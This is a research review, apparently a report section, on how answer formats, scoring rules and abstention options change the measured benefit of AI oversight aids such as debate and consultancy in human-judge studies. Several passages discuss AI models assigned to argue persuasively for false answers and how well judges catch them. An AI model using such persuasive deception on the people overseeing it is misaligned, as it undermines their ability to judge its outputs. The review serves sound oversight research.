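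Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, combined results from six groups totaling 1,191 students. Scores were on average 0.52 standard deviations lower without answer options, but the confidence interval ran from 1.34 lower to 0.30 higher. Five groups did worse without options, by an average of 0.86 standard deviations, while the sixth, from a 2023 study by Dhok and colleagues, did 1.05 standard deviations better.

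Dhok and colleagues marked the typed answers by hand, which Sher and colleagues considered a high risk of bias. Lenient marking could have reversed the usual advantage of having answer options, although nobody has shown that it did. In a study of an oversight aid, leniency would cancel out if it were equal for all participants, but it would distort the measured gain if graders were more lenient with those who had the aid, so graders should not know who had it.

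A shift in average scores can leave the ranking of people almost unchanged. *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items* (Rodriguez, 2003) combined 56 correlations between scores in the two formats. When both versions used the same question text, the average correlation approached 1 after adjustment for measurement error. But these correlations only show how people compare with one another, and an aid could still change how everyone uses the answer options.

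Even a pure level shift matters when someone compares a score with a fixed standard. In *Standard setting Very Short Answer Questions* (Sam, Millar and colleagues, 2022), trained educators set pass marks for two 50-question tests about the same patients. Educators who could see the correct answers set a lower pass mark for the very-short-answer test than for the other test. Similarly, if an AI developer required human reviewers to reach 90% accuracy, reviewers could meet that requirement more easily if they had options to choose from.

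Short typed answers can be quick and inexpensive to mark, which weakens the cost argument for fixed options. Marking all the typed answers from the 20 medical schools took clinicians an estimated 24.5 hours, or 1.25 seconds per answer, and cost £2,655. The typed test also had higher internal consistency, meaning that students who did well on one question were more likely to do well on the others.

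### Format effects in people and AI models

AI models also answer more accurately when given answer options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models on 150 questions about the news, once with five options and once without. Across 850 pairs of answers, the main patterns held in both formats, including the ranking of the models. The study still treats accuracy with options as an upper limit on accuracy in open-ended use.

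A change of format may affect people and models differently. In a pilot for *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), nine people solved text versions of abstract reasoning puzzles with eight answer options and without any. Their average accuracy was similar in the two formats. Some did better with options and others without, although everyone who answered the follow-up questionnaire preferred having options. The AI models showed much larger differences between formats.

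Nine people are too few to rule out a moderate level shift. Options may also help less with puzzles than with medical questions, because people can work out the answer to a puzzle but have to remember which test to order. Still, the contrast suggests that when an oversight study uses a model as the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did, any effect of format on an aid's benefit might not apply to people.

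### Which explanations people ask for

Every question so far had a right answer. In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) instead studied which kind of explanation people prefer from an AI system. Participants read scenarios about a program that classifies texts, and its output matched what a user would expect in only some of them. One group chose the explanation they wanted from a list, and another group described it in their own words.

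When the output was as expected, people who chose from the list and people who wrote their own answers gave similar responses. Most wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted a factual one, which identifies the features of the text that led to the output. When the output was unexpected, the people who chose from the list disagreed with one another. Those who wrote their own answers slightly favoured a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the system's internal workings produced the output.

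The list of choices may be part of the reason. Riveiro's (2024) slides about this work, *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies*, show five choices: factual, counterfactual (what would have to be different for the system to give another output), a hybrid of the two, other information, and no explanation. None of these is a mechanistic explanation, so people who wanted one would have had to choose "other information" or settle for another option.

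The multiple-choice options reflected what the researchers were investigating. In earlier work, they had predicted that counterfactual explanations would suit incorrect outputs, but their results did not support this. From the multiple-choice results alone, they could have concluded that people have no shared preference when a system surprises them. The written answers suggested a preference that was not among the options.

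The evidence for this preference is fairly weak. According to the slides, the multiple-choice study (162 participants) and the free-text study (55 participants) were separate, so the groups may have differed in ways other than response format. The preference for mechanistic explanations was also slight, and people may want an explanation that does not help them judge the system's output. Riveiro and Thill nevertheless suggest that sensitivity to the experimental set-up could account for some of the disagreement in research on explanations.

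A direct question can also create the appearance of demand for explanations. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) cites earlier evidence that people tend to say yes when researchers ask whether they would like one in a specific case. Its survey therefore asked open-ended questions about people's past experiences with software.

### What nurses report and what they look at

The response format can also change how people do the task. In *Toward Scalable Research* (2025), 755 nursing students and 18 licensed nurses used a display of patient data with an AI system that predicted emergencies. Each participant assessed 10 real past cases, half of them emergencies, and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They also explained why they were concerned and what they thought had contributed to the AI's prediction.

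For these explanations, 713 participants wrote free text, which researchers sorted into categories. The other 60 could tick any number of items on a list of the data sources in the display. Participants with the list were significantly more likely to report 11 of the 15 categories compared. The largest differences were for the patient's history, laboratory results and medications. There was no significant difference for heart rate and blood oxygen, which people often mentioned in free text anyway.

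People given the list also cited the AI much more often as a reason for their own concern. A researcher measuring how heavily nurses rely on AI could therefore get a higher figure by offering "the AI's prediction" as a box to tick. The study can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because people may forget to write down a real influence or may tick a box for something that hardly affected them.

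The list jogged people's memories when they explained their decisions, but it also changed which data they looked at. The display recorded which data participants opened. Only 52% of those who wrote free text looked at the patient's medications, compared with 87.5% of those who had the list. Participants with the list were also more likely to look at blood pressure and laboratory results. Since each person assessed 10 patients and knew what the questions would be, they could use the list as a checklist for the next patient.

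There was little evidence that this improved their judgement. The researchers compared concern ratings for 40 combinations of patient and type of AI assistance. Ratings for four combinations differed significantly between the formats, but none of these differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The 60 people with the list gave only 580 responses, or 14 to 15 per combination, so the study could have missed small or moderate effects. The wording of the questions also differed somewhat between the formats.

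A response form that works as a checklist gives some help to everyone, including people in the comparison condition. For example, a critique's main value may be to remind a reviewer to check a patient's medications. If the form is free-text, only people who read the critique get this reminder, but a list that includes medications gives it to everyone and makes the critique appear less useful. The form itself would cause this interaction, and correcting the scores for guessing would not remove it.

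### Studies that vary both the aid and the format

The nurses study comes close to testing for such an interaction, because it also varied the AI assistance. Participants saw no AI output, the AI's predictions, its explanations, or both. But everyone rated their concern on the same scale from 0 to 10, so the format of the judgement never changed. The researchers compared the two question formats within each combination of patient and assistance, and did not report whether the AI's overall benefit differed between the formats.

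Another comparison, between probabilities and yes/no answers, comes close to changing only the response format. In a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants read profiles of criminal defendants and received an AI system's risk assessment. For each defendant, they gave a probability of re-arrest and a yes/no prediction. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed these answers and put both on the same payoff scale. People who had the AI's advice did better than the human-only baseline when giving probabilities, but about as well as the baseline when giving yes/no answers.

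Someone who saw only the yes/no answers could therefore conclude that the advice was useless. One possible reason is that yes/no answers hide small improvements. If the advice lowers a participant's estimate from 40% to 20% for a defendant who is not re-arrested, the participant might answer "no" both times. The yes/no score then stays the same, but the squared error of the probability falls from 0.16 to 0.04. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Fogliato and colleagues found that people's yes/no answers did not follow any consistent rule based on their probability estimates.

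This is the closest available evidence that response format can change the conclusion about an aid, but it has two weaknesses. Participants gave both answers about the same defendant, so one answer could have influenced the other. The reanalysis also compared each format with its own baseline, but did not directly test whether the benefit of the advice differed between formats.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) collected data that could in principle show whether response format changes the measured usefulness of an aid. Their participants judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw an AI recommendation with the evidence for it, another saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. In the main experiment, 302 people divided 100 points among the prices according to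 how likely each seemed. In a separate experiment, 95 other people did the same task but also had to explain each decision in writing.

In the main experiment, the people who saw evidence about all three prices did best. Their average Brier score, a measure of squared error for which lower is better, was 0.267, compared with 0.290 for those who saw a recommendation. Le and colleagues asked for written reasons only in a second experiment, because they expected that writing them would make people think harder and could change their decisions. They used that experiment only to study the reasons and did not report whether the same aid did best in it.

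That comparison would probably have been inconclusive anyway, because the second experiment had only about 30 people per aid. If their scores varied as much as those in the main experiment, the researchers could have reliably detected only an interaction of about 0.055 or larger, which is more than twice the 0.023 advantage that the interaction would have to change.

More often, researchers vary the aid and keep the format fixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of AI help for people who rated whether statements were factual. Search results with evidence led to significantly higher accuracy than a debate did. The ranking might change if raters had to write down what was wrong with a statement, since a debate might help more with that. Researchers can run larger crossed experiments. For example, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026)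 varied both AI advice and the stakes of the decision in a study of 799 people.

No published experiment appears to have tested a debate, a critique or an interpretability tool on the same questions in two response formats and compared the benefits. We therefore don't know whether a debate that helps people choose between two answers would also help them write one. When studies with different formats produce different results for an aid, the cause may be the format, but it may also be differences in the tasks, the participants or the aid itself.

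An experiment could be useful with 864 independent answers, about a third of the number required to measure the interaction itself. Suppose a debate raises two-option accuracy from 60% to 70%, and researchers want to know whether people learned the answers or only ruled out distractors. Free-response accuracy should rise from 20% to 40% if people learned the answers, and stay at 20% if they only ruled out distractors. With 79 free-response answers per condition, an observed gain of zero would have a margin of error of about 12 points, small enough to exclude a gain of 20. The two-option part would need another 353 answers per condition, which brings the total to 864.

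## Studies of debate and AI assistance with fixed answer options

The evidence that debate helps people comes from studies that each used one response format, usually a choice between two answers. In most of these studies, people who heard a debate chose the right answer more often than people who heard a single adviser. But the size of this advantage depends on how well people would have done without help and how often the single adviser was right, and the researchers' choices largely determined both.

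### From four options to two

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both reduced QuALITY's four answer options to two, the correct answer and the strongest distractor. Even with a tempting distractor, the judge's task is easier than most real supervision.

One reason is that nobody has to come up with the right answer. When someone asks an AI assistant an open question, the assistant may never propose the right answer, and then even a perfect judge could only reject what it offers. In a two-option debate, the researchers have already assigned one side to defend the right answer.

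The format also leaves out cases where both answers are wrong, so a judge who catches one debater in a lie can safely choose the other answer.

Fixed options also restrict the dishonest debater. A system answering an open question could choose whichever falsehood was easiest to defend, but in these studies it must defend the wrong answer the researchers assigned. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore describe average cases, not the worst falsehoods a system might find.

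Even carefully selected questions do not always have one clearly right answer. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who had read the stories, whether the official answer was correct. The debaters rated it as arguable 10% of the time and as probably or definitely wrong another 3%. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that the best possible accuracy was about 92.5%. They told judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, so a judge who noticed a flawed question still had to guess the writer's choice. A "neither" option would have let the judge report the flaw.

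### Debates about stories the judge has not read

Parrish and colleagues had earlier found no benefit from debate in a study whose judges could briefly read the passage. In 2023, Michael and colleagues were the first to find a benefit on a realistic task. They recruited 19 people to act as both debaters and judges: 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student. The debaters could quote short extracts from the story, and the judge decided when to stop. Consultants had twice as much space per round as each debater.

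Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Correcting for chance lowers these scores to 68% and 48%. The 10-point difference in uncorrected accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.04), with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 20 points. The interval should probably be wider, because the same few people made many of the judgements. Consultancies also began four months after the debates did, so the conditions differed in timing and in who took part.

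Michael and colleagues also scored the judges' probabilities, using the formula that gives −1 for an even split between the two answers. Judges averaged −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies. The penalty for length accounts for only about 0.2 points of the consultancy score. Without it, the consultancy judges would still have scored no better than people who always said 50%, because a confident error lowers the score far more than a hesitant one. Consultancy therefore looks useful when researchers count right answers (74%, well above chance), but not when they score probabilities.

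The same study tested GPT-4, then a leading model, as the debater and as the consultant. Judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies, so debate had no advantage. Judges did better when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was bad at lying. They also suggest that catching it in a lie was a strong sign that the other answer was right, which follows only because there were two options.

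In 2024, Khan and colleagues found a clear advantage for debate between AI models. They used a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, and improved its arguments by generating 16 candidates at each turn and keeping the one that a second model rated most persuasive. They trained 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. In the test phase, these judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

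| Study | Help the judge received | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Debate between people | 84% | 68% |
| Michael and colleagues | Human consultant | 74% | 48% |
| Michael and colleagues | Debate between AI systems | 78% | 56% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI consultant | 80% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | Debate between AI systems | 88% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI consultant | 78% | 56% |
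| Khan and colleagues | None | 60% | 20% |

Khan and colleagues ran each protocol in two versions, one in which judges read a finished transcript and one in which they took part by asking questions. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both versions, and asking questions did not make judges of debates more accurate.

People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%. Debate closed 70% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, and consultancy closed 45%. Debate is still ahead, but both look less useful by this measure than by raw accuracy.

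The results for AI debaters may differ because some of the AI systems were more persuasive than others. In separate tests with AI models as judges, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Debate therefore has a smaller advantage over a consultant that lies badly, as GPT-4 did in 2023, than over one that lies well.

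### Debates about COVID-19

Judges of these story debates began with almost no opinion. In Michael and colleagues' study, the judges' initial probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Supervisors often have prior opinions, so for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues chose a subject on which people already disagreed.

One study recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical masks. This task also has two options, but it needs no distractor because the alternative to each claim is that it is false. Each participant gave an answer, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again.

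Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debate sessions and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, in 448 consultancy sessions. Corrected for chance, it rose from 26% to 40% with debate and fell from 23% to 20% with consultancy. People with mainstream beliefs were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the advantage was less than 5 points and not statistically significant. Their accuracy did improve with debate, but by about as much as with consultancy.

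Rahman and colleagues report that judges' accuracy with consultancy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant was wrong. The consultant strongly influenced judges, but the average shows no benefit because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. The researchers had the consultant argue for the wrong answer about half the time.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

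Carro and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which people could form a first impression but were unlikely to have firm views. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments, including supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. In one pair, the true statement is that the US banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false statement is that the US paid for exploratory research into such flights in the 1970s but later concluded that they were not viable.

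Participants had to choose one statement from each pair, even though such statements can both be true. For example, a government could fund research into supersonic flight and also ban passenger flights. The researchers wrote the statements, and no outside experts checked them. If a false statement was partly true, a forced choice would have hidden this.

Each participant judged only one pair. They first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that someone had, or had not, built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two specific statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from, so their advantage over the judge was their broader knowledge and skill in argument.

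Of the 92 people who judged a debate in this way, 38 (41.3%) chose the true statement before the debate and 53 (57.6%) did afterwards. Another 80 people questioned a consultant instead, and the number who chose correctly fell from 41 (51.25%) to 39 (48.75%). The chance-corrected score rose from −17% to 15% with debate and fell from 2.5% to −2.5% with consultancy.

#### How much of the gain could be guessing

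If everyone had guessed at random between the two answers after the debate, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to 50% on average. That 8.7-point rise is more than half of the 16.3 points that Carro and colleagues observed. The 95% confidence interval for final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes 50%, so the results for these 92 people do not establish that people do better than chance after reading a debate.

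The before-and-after comparison was nevertheless significant under McNemar's test, which counts only people who changed their answers. Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. If both kinds of switch were equally likely, such an uneven split would be rare (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests). This is good evidence that more people moved towards the truth than away from it, but it doesn't show that their final answers were better than chance.

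More people began wrong (54) than right (38), so people who guessed again would switch to the true statement more often than to the false one. If all 23 switches were guesses, on average about 13.5 would be to the true statement and 9.5 to the false one. Four or fewer would be to the false statement only about 1.4% of the time. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although the 1.4% figure is not corrected for the many other tests in the study.

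Two other groups in the same study provide stronger evidence. They also read a debate and answered again before discussing the question with other people or with AI models. The number of right answers rose from 66 to 80 out of 127 in one group and from 53 to 57 out of 105 in the other. Including the original 92 people, accuracy across all 324 rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The confidence interval for the final figure is about 53% to 64%, which excludes chance.

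The combined group gained 10 points, with an interval from about 5 to 16. This is probably a better estimate of the effect of debate than the original group's 16 points, because that group started unusually low. The other two groups started at 52% and 50%, so they had less to gain from guessing.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The original debate group finished 9 points ahead of the consultancy group, but the interval around this difference runs from 6 points behind to 24 points ahead. The debate group also started 10 points behind, so comparing how much each group improved favours debate more strongly, but part of that advantage may come from the low starting point.

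#### The case for balanced beliefs

Carro and colleagues wanted roughly half of the participants in each condition to begin with the true general belief, so they randomly removed some responses from any overrepresented side. They argue that this balance helps separate the effect of a debate from what people already knew. High accuracy after a debate might reflect prior knowledge if nearly everyone began with the right belief, and few people would have errors to correct. If most began with the wrong belief instead, researchers could hardly see whether debates also lead people to abandon right answers. A similar mix in each condition also makes the conditions easier to compare.

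Having only two options suits this design because a group that starts near 50% accuracy can get worse by about as much as it can improve. With four options, a group guessing at random would start near 25%, and a debate could correct about three times as many answers as it could make wrong.

However, balancing people's general beliefs did not balance the specific answers on which the researchers scored them. People's general beliefs matched their specific answers only 67% of the time across the human experiments. The consultancy condition also had 48 people who held the true general belief and 32 who held the false one, compared with 47 and 45 in the debate condition.

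A balanced sample also gives misinformed people more weight than they might have in practice. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, still below chance, among debate judges with the false general belief, and from 62% to 70% among those with the true belief. Neither change was significant on its own after correction. If the larger gain among misinformed judges is real, the average gain from a debate would be smaller in a better-informed population.

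### The consultant who is wrong half the time

In all four studies, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this rate to give consultancy the same even odds as debate, but noted that a real model might be right more than half the time.

This choice has a large effect on the comparison. Let r be the share of questions on which the consultant is right, a the judge's accuracy on those questions, and b the judge's accuracy when the consultant is wrong. Then

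accuracy with a consultant = r × a + (1 − r) × b

A judge who believes everything has a = 1 and b = 0, so their accuracy equals r. This is 50% with an assigned consultant and 90% with a model that chooses its own answers and is right 90% of the time.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, a was 84% and b was 37%. The table shows how their judges would have done with more reliable consultants if they had responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the study.

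| How often the consultant is right | A judge who believes everything | Judges like those in the study | Judges after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 72% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% |

Consultancy overtakes debate when the consultant is right about 70% of the time. People would probably trust the consultant more if they knew it was usually right, which would raise a and lower b. So the finding that debate beats consultancy does not mean that people with a mostly reliable assistant would get more answers right by listening to a debate instead.

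Debate could still be better at catching errors. When the consultant was wrong, judges accepted its answer 63% of the time, while debate judges chose the wrong answer 30% of the time. Someone mainly concerned about rare but serious errors might prefer debate even if it lowered overall accuracy. But this advantage may be smaller on questions that a model would get wrong by itself, because a model that does not know the right answer will probably argue for it badly.

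#### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare oversight methods. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which an AI system chooses its answer freely and the judge always believes it. Since current models usually give true answers to questions they can solve, OpenTrust would score higher on judge accuracy than methods that rely on a weak judge's own decisions, even though it provides no oversight.

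They also consider the assigned consultant a weak baseline. They argue that if debate beats it, this shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. An unaided judge is also a poor comparison, having less information than one who has heard a debate.

Their alternative is to measure how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth. For each question, the system argues for the true answer in one session and for the false answer in another. The agent score difference is

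ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

where p_true is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing the system argue for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing the system argue for that. In their example, these are 0.8 and 0.6, and the score is 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from different sessions. Under OpenTrust both equal 1, so the score is zero and honesty brings no advantage.

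When two equally skilled debaters speak at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript whichever side the system is on. The two probabilities then add up to 1, and the score rises with the judge's confidence in the truth. ASD and the judge's own score are therefore equivalent for these debates, but they can differ for consultancy.

ASD can be roughly calculated from Rahman and colleagues' results by using the share of judges who accepted an answer in place of each judge's probability. Judges accepted the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, which gives an ASD of about 0.29. After debates, they chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%, which gives about 0.85. Debate therefore gave the AI system a much stronger incentive to be honest, regardless of how often the consultant was right. ASD is a good measure for developers who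 want to train a model on people's judgements, but accuracy at a realistic error rate matters more to people who only want the right answer.

Calculating ASD properly requires a probability from every judge, which a forced choice does not provide. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with an AI model rather than a person as the judge. Debate scored highest, and consultancy scored lower than having the judge answer alone.

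The measure also requires a model that can convincingly imitate a dishonest one. GPT-4 apparently could not do this in Michael and colleagues' study, where judges accepted the AI consultant's answer 74% of the time when it was right and only 13% when it was wrong. By the same rough calculation, AI consultancy scores 1.7 and AI debate 1.3, but consultancy appears to reward honesty more only because the model was bad at lying.

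### When people know some of the answers

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues used a more natural form of AI assistance. Participants chatted freely with an AI model that had no assigned side, then chose from four answer options. One set of questions came from QuALITY, with five minutes for each story. The other came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects from school to professional level.

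| Who answered | MMLU accuracy | MMLU chance-corrected | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 43% | 48.6% | 31% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 43% | 59.2% | 46% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 54% | 66.9% | 56% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 67% | 76.8% | 69% |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone, even when the researchers prompted it with their best method. This is a stronger result than beating an assigned consultant, because someone who only repeated the model's answers could not have outscored the model.

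The study was small, however, with only four participants behind each human figure. Each answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. The researchers had recruited five people each for MMLU and QuALITY, but excluded one from each group for doing far better than the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real supervisors usually can't do, though the participants' accuracy hardly improved during the task.

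The answer options helped people use the model. Some participants asked it about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time, to look for contradictions. They reported that this kept the model focused and made it less likely to invent support for a false answer. Without a list of options, they would have had to think of answers to test, so the same assistant might have helped them less on free-response questions.

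Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations and suggested that part of the success had a simpler explanation: people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answers. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful questioning had been the main source of the gain, longer conversations might have produced better answers.

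Simple arithmetic shows that this strategy could work well enough. After correction for guessing, people alone knew about 43% of the MMLU answers. If they answered those themselves and accepted the model's direct answer to the rest, their accuracy would be

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756

This is almost exactly the 75.4% they achieved. The match may be partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the model does equally well on questions people know and questions they don't. It probably does worse on questions they don't know, in which case the strategy would score lower and people must have gained something from questioning the model. The link between long conversations and wrong answers could also exist because people asked more about difficult questions.

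The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, about 5 points below what people achieved with the model. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on these questions. Here participants had the story in front of them, and several described asking the model for a quotation and checking it against the text. Such checking is closer to the skill that oversight requires, because it can expose an error on a question the person could not have answered alone.

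The distinction matters more as models improve. Under the simple strategy, people add to the model's accuracy only when they know the answer and the model gets it wrong. With the MMLU figures, the gain is 0.43 × 0.428, or about 18 points. If the model were right 95% of the time and people knew no more than before, the gain would be only about 2 points. When Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer unaided, people with an AI assistant scored 71%, compared with 75% for the model alone.

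## Studies that let people abstain or state confidence

When people are forced to choose an answer, a correct guess scores the same as a correct answer they were sure of. The difference matters in oversight because a supervisor who knows they are unsure can ask for help or hold back an AI system's answer. Researchers can measure this difference by asking people for a probability or letting them decline to answer. Both formats need a rule for scoring responses, and the conclusion about an aid can depend on that rule.

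### How to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared distance between a stated probability and the truth. If a judge gives probability p to the right answer, then

Brier score = (1 − p)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Some researchers add up the squared errors for both options instead, which doubles every score on a two-option question. Someone who always says 50% then scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. The logarithmic score, which Michael and colleagues used with a small charge for length, is

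log score = log₂(p)

It is 0 for a judge who was certain and right, and falls without limit as p approaches zero.

| Confidence in the chosen answer | Outcome | Forced choice | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Right | 1 | 0.16 | −0.74 |
| 99% | Right | 1 | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| 60% | Wrong | 0 | 0.36 | −1.32 |
| 99% | Wrong | 0 | 0.98 | −6.64 |

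Both are proper scoring rules, so honesty pays. Suppose a judge believes that an answer is right with probability q but reports r. Their expected Brier score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when r equals q. Simpler payments often lack this property. If researchers paid a dollar multiplied by the probability on the right answer, a judge who was 60% sure would expect 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r), or 0.4 + 0.2r dollars, and would earn most by claiming to be certain.

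An aid can still improve results under one proper scoring rule and worsen them under another. Suppose people without the aid are right 80% of the time and always say 80%. With the aid, they are right 90% of the time but always say 99.9%. Their Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.10, while their log score worsens from −0.72 to −1.00, about the same as if they always said 50%. The log score is the better choice if a confident error would be disastrous, but a few careless answers can dominate the average.

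### When it pays to abstain

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns nothing. Someone who is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p)L from answering, which is positive only if p/(1 − p) is greater than L. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, researchers should therefore set

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 1.5 points at 60%, 3 points at 75% (0.75/0.25) and 9 points at 90%. The examiners' correction for guessing is a special case in which the threshold equals the chance level. With four options, it subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer, so a blind guess breaks even on average.

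The formula lets researchers match a study's penalty for wrong answers to the harm they would do in a given job. If a wrong answer that slips through does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, people should answer only when they are at least 90% sure. In signal detection terms, the penalty determines where people should set their criterion.

### Debate with an option to abstain

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, had judges answer on a seven-point slider with "abstain" in the middle and three levels of confidence on either side. Their earlier single-turn study had found no benefit from one argument for each answer, so they hired professional writers to add counter-arguments. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgement, with access to the story and selected snippets from it. In one condition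 they also saw the arguments, and later the counter-arguments.

Parrish and colleagues recruited 32 judges and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. In a survey after the pilot, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they disliked appearing indecisive or thought they were supposed to pick the answer that sounded more correct. Judges were also more confident than the researchers had expected. The researchers therefore changed the payments, told judges that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task, and promised not to disqualify anyone for abstaining often.

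The table shows both payment schemes. The confidence ranges follow from comparing the expected payment at each position on the slider.

| Slider position | Weak incentive to abstain: payment if right / wrong | Best choice when confidence is | Strong incentive to abstain: payment if right / wrong | Best choice when confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | $0.15 either way | Below 57% | $0.20 either way | Below 71% |
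| Slightly confident | $0.30 / −$0.05 | 57–63% | $0.35 / −$0.17 | 71–76% |
| Moderately confident | $0.45 / −$0.30 | 63–67% | $0.40 / −$0.33 | 76–81% |
| Completely confident | $0.60 / −$0.60 | Above 67% | $0.45 / −$0.55 | Above 81% |

Parrish and colleagues give the thresholds for answering as 60% and 75% because they calculated expected payments in steps of five percentage points. Under the weak incentive, a judge with no idea of the answer lost only 2.5 cents on average by claiming to be slightly confident instead of abstaining, compared with 11 cents under the strong incentive. The slider was also less informative than it looks, because under the weak incentive a judge who was 70% sure and one who was 99% sure should both have moved it all the way to one end.

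The next table gives the results of the first judgement, before any counter-arguments, as percentages of all responses. The last two rows rescore these results with penalties of one and three points per wrong answer.

| | Weak incentive, no arguments | Weak incentive, arguments | Strong incentive, no arguments | Strong incentive, arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 74.8 | 72.8 | 63.3 | 60.6 |
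| Wrong | 17.1 | 20.4 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Abstained | 8.0 | 6.8 | 23.0 | 26.1 |
| Right minus wrong | 57.7 | 52.4 | 49.6 | 47.3 |
| Right minus three times wrong | 23.5 | 11.6 | 22.2 | 20.7 |

When only right answers count, the arguments seem to do slightly more harm under the strong incentive (2.7 points) than under the weak one (2.0). If each wrong answer loses three points, the arguments instead do more harm under the weak incentive (about 12 points) than under the strong one (1.5).

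Part of the 12-point gap comes from the rescoring. A penalty of three suits judges who answer only when they are at least 75% confident, but judges under the weak incentive had good reason to answer at 60%. Rescoring with a penalty of 1.5, which matches their actual threshold, reduces the gap to about 7 points.

Judges who saw arguments seem to have gained more from abstaining. Without arguments, moving from the weak to the strong incentive cut right answers by 11.5 points and wrong answers by 3.4 points, so about 77% of the answers the judges gave up would have been right, close to the break-even rate of 75%. With arguments, only about 63% would have been right. These estimates assume that the questions were equally hard under both incentives. Practice may also have helped the judges, because the strong incentive came later.

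None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. After removing abstentions, Parrish and colleagues found no effect of the arguments, the incentive or the second judgement, and no interaction among them. On the full seven-point scale, only the incentive had an effect. They suggest that arguments may be more harmful when little is at stake, but without a significant interaction, this is only a hypothesis.

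The three-point penalty magnifies the random error as well as the gap, so the larger gap is not stronger evidence of harm. Researchers would need about 2,650 independent answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12-point gap under this penalty.

The second judgement also shows why judges in the comparison condition need a second attempt. Under the strong incentive, right answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after judges had read the counter-arguments, but they rose almost as much, from 63.3% to 66.7%, among judges who saw no arguments. The first increase is therefore weak evidence that longer debate helps.

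Letting judges abstain also changes the debaters' task. Debaters who defended a wrong answer earned the same bonus when the judge abstained as when the judge chose that answer. They therefore only had to create enough doubt for the judge to abstain, whereas in a forced choice they would have had to make the wrong answer look better than the right one.

### AI advice that stops people abstaining

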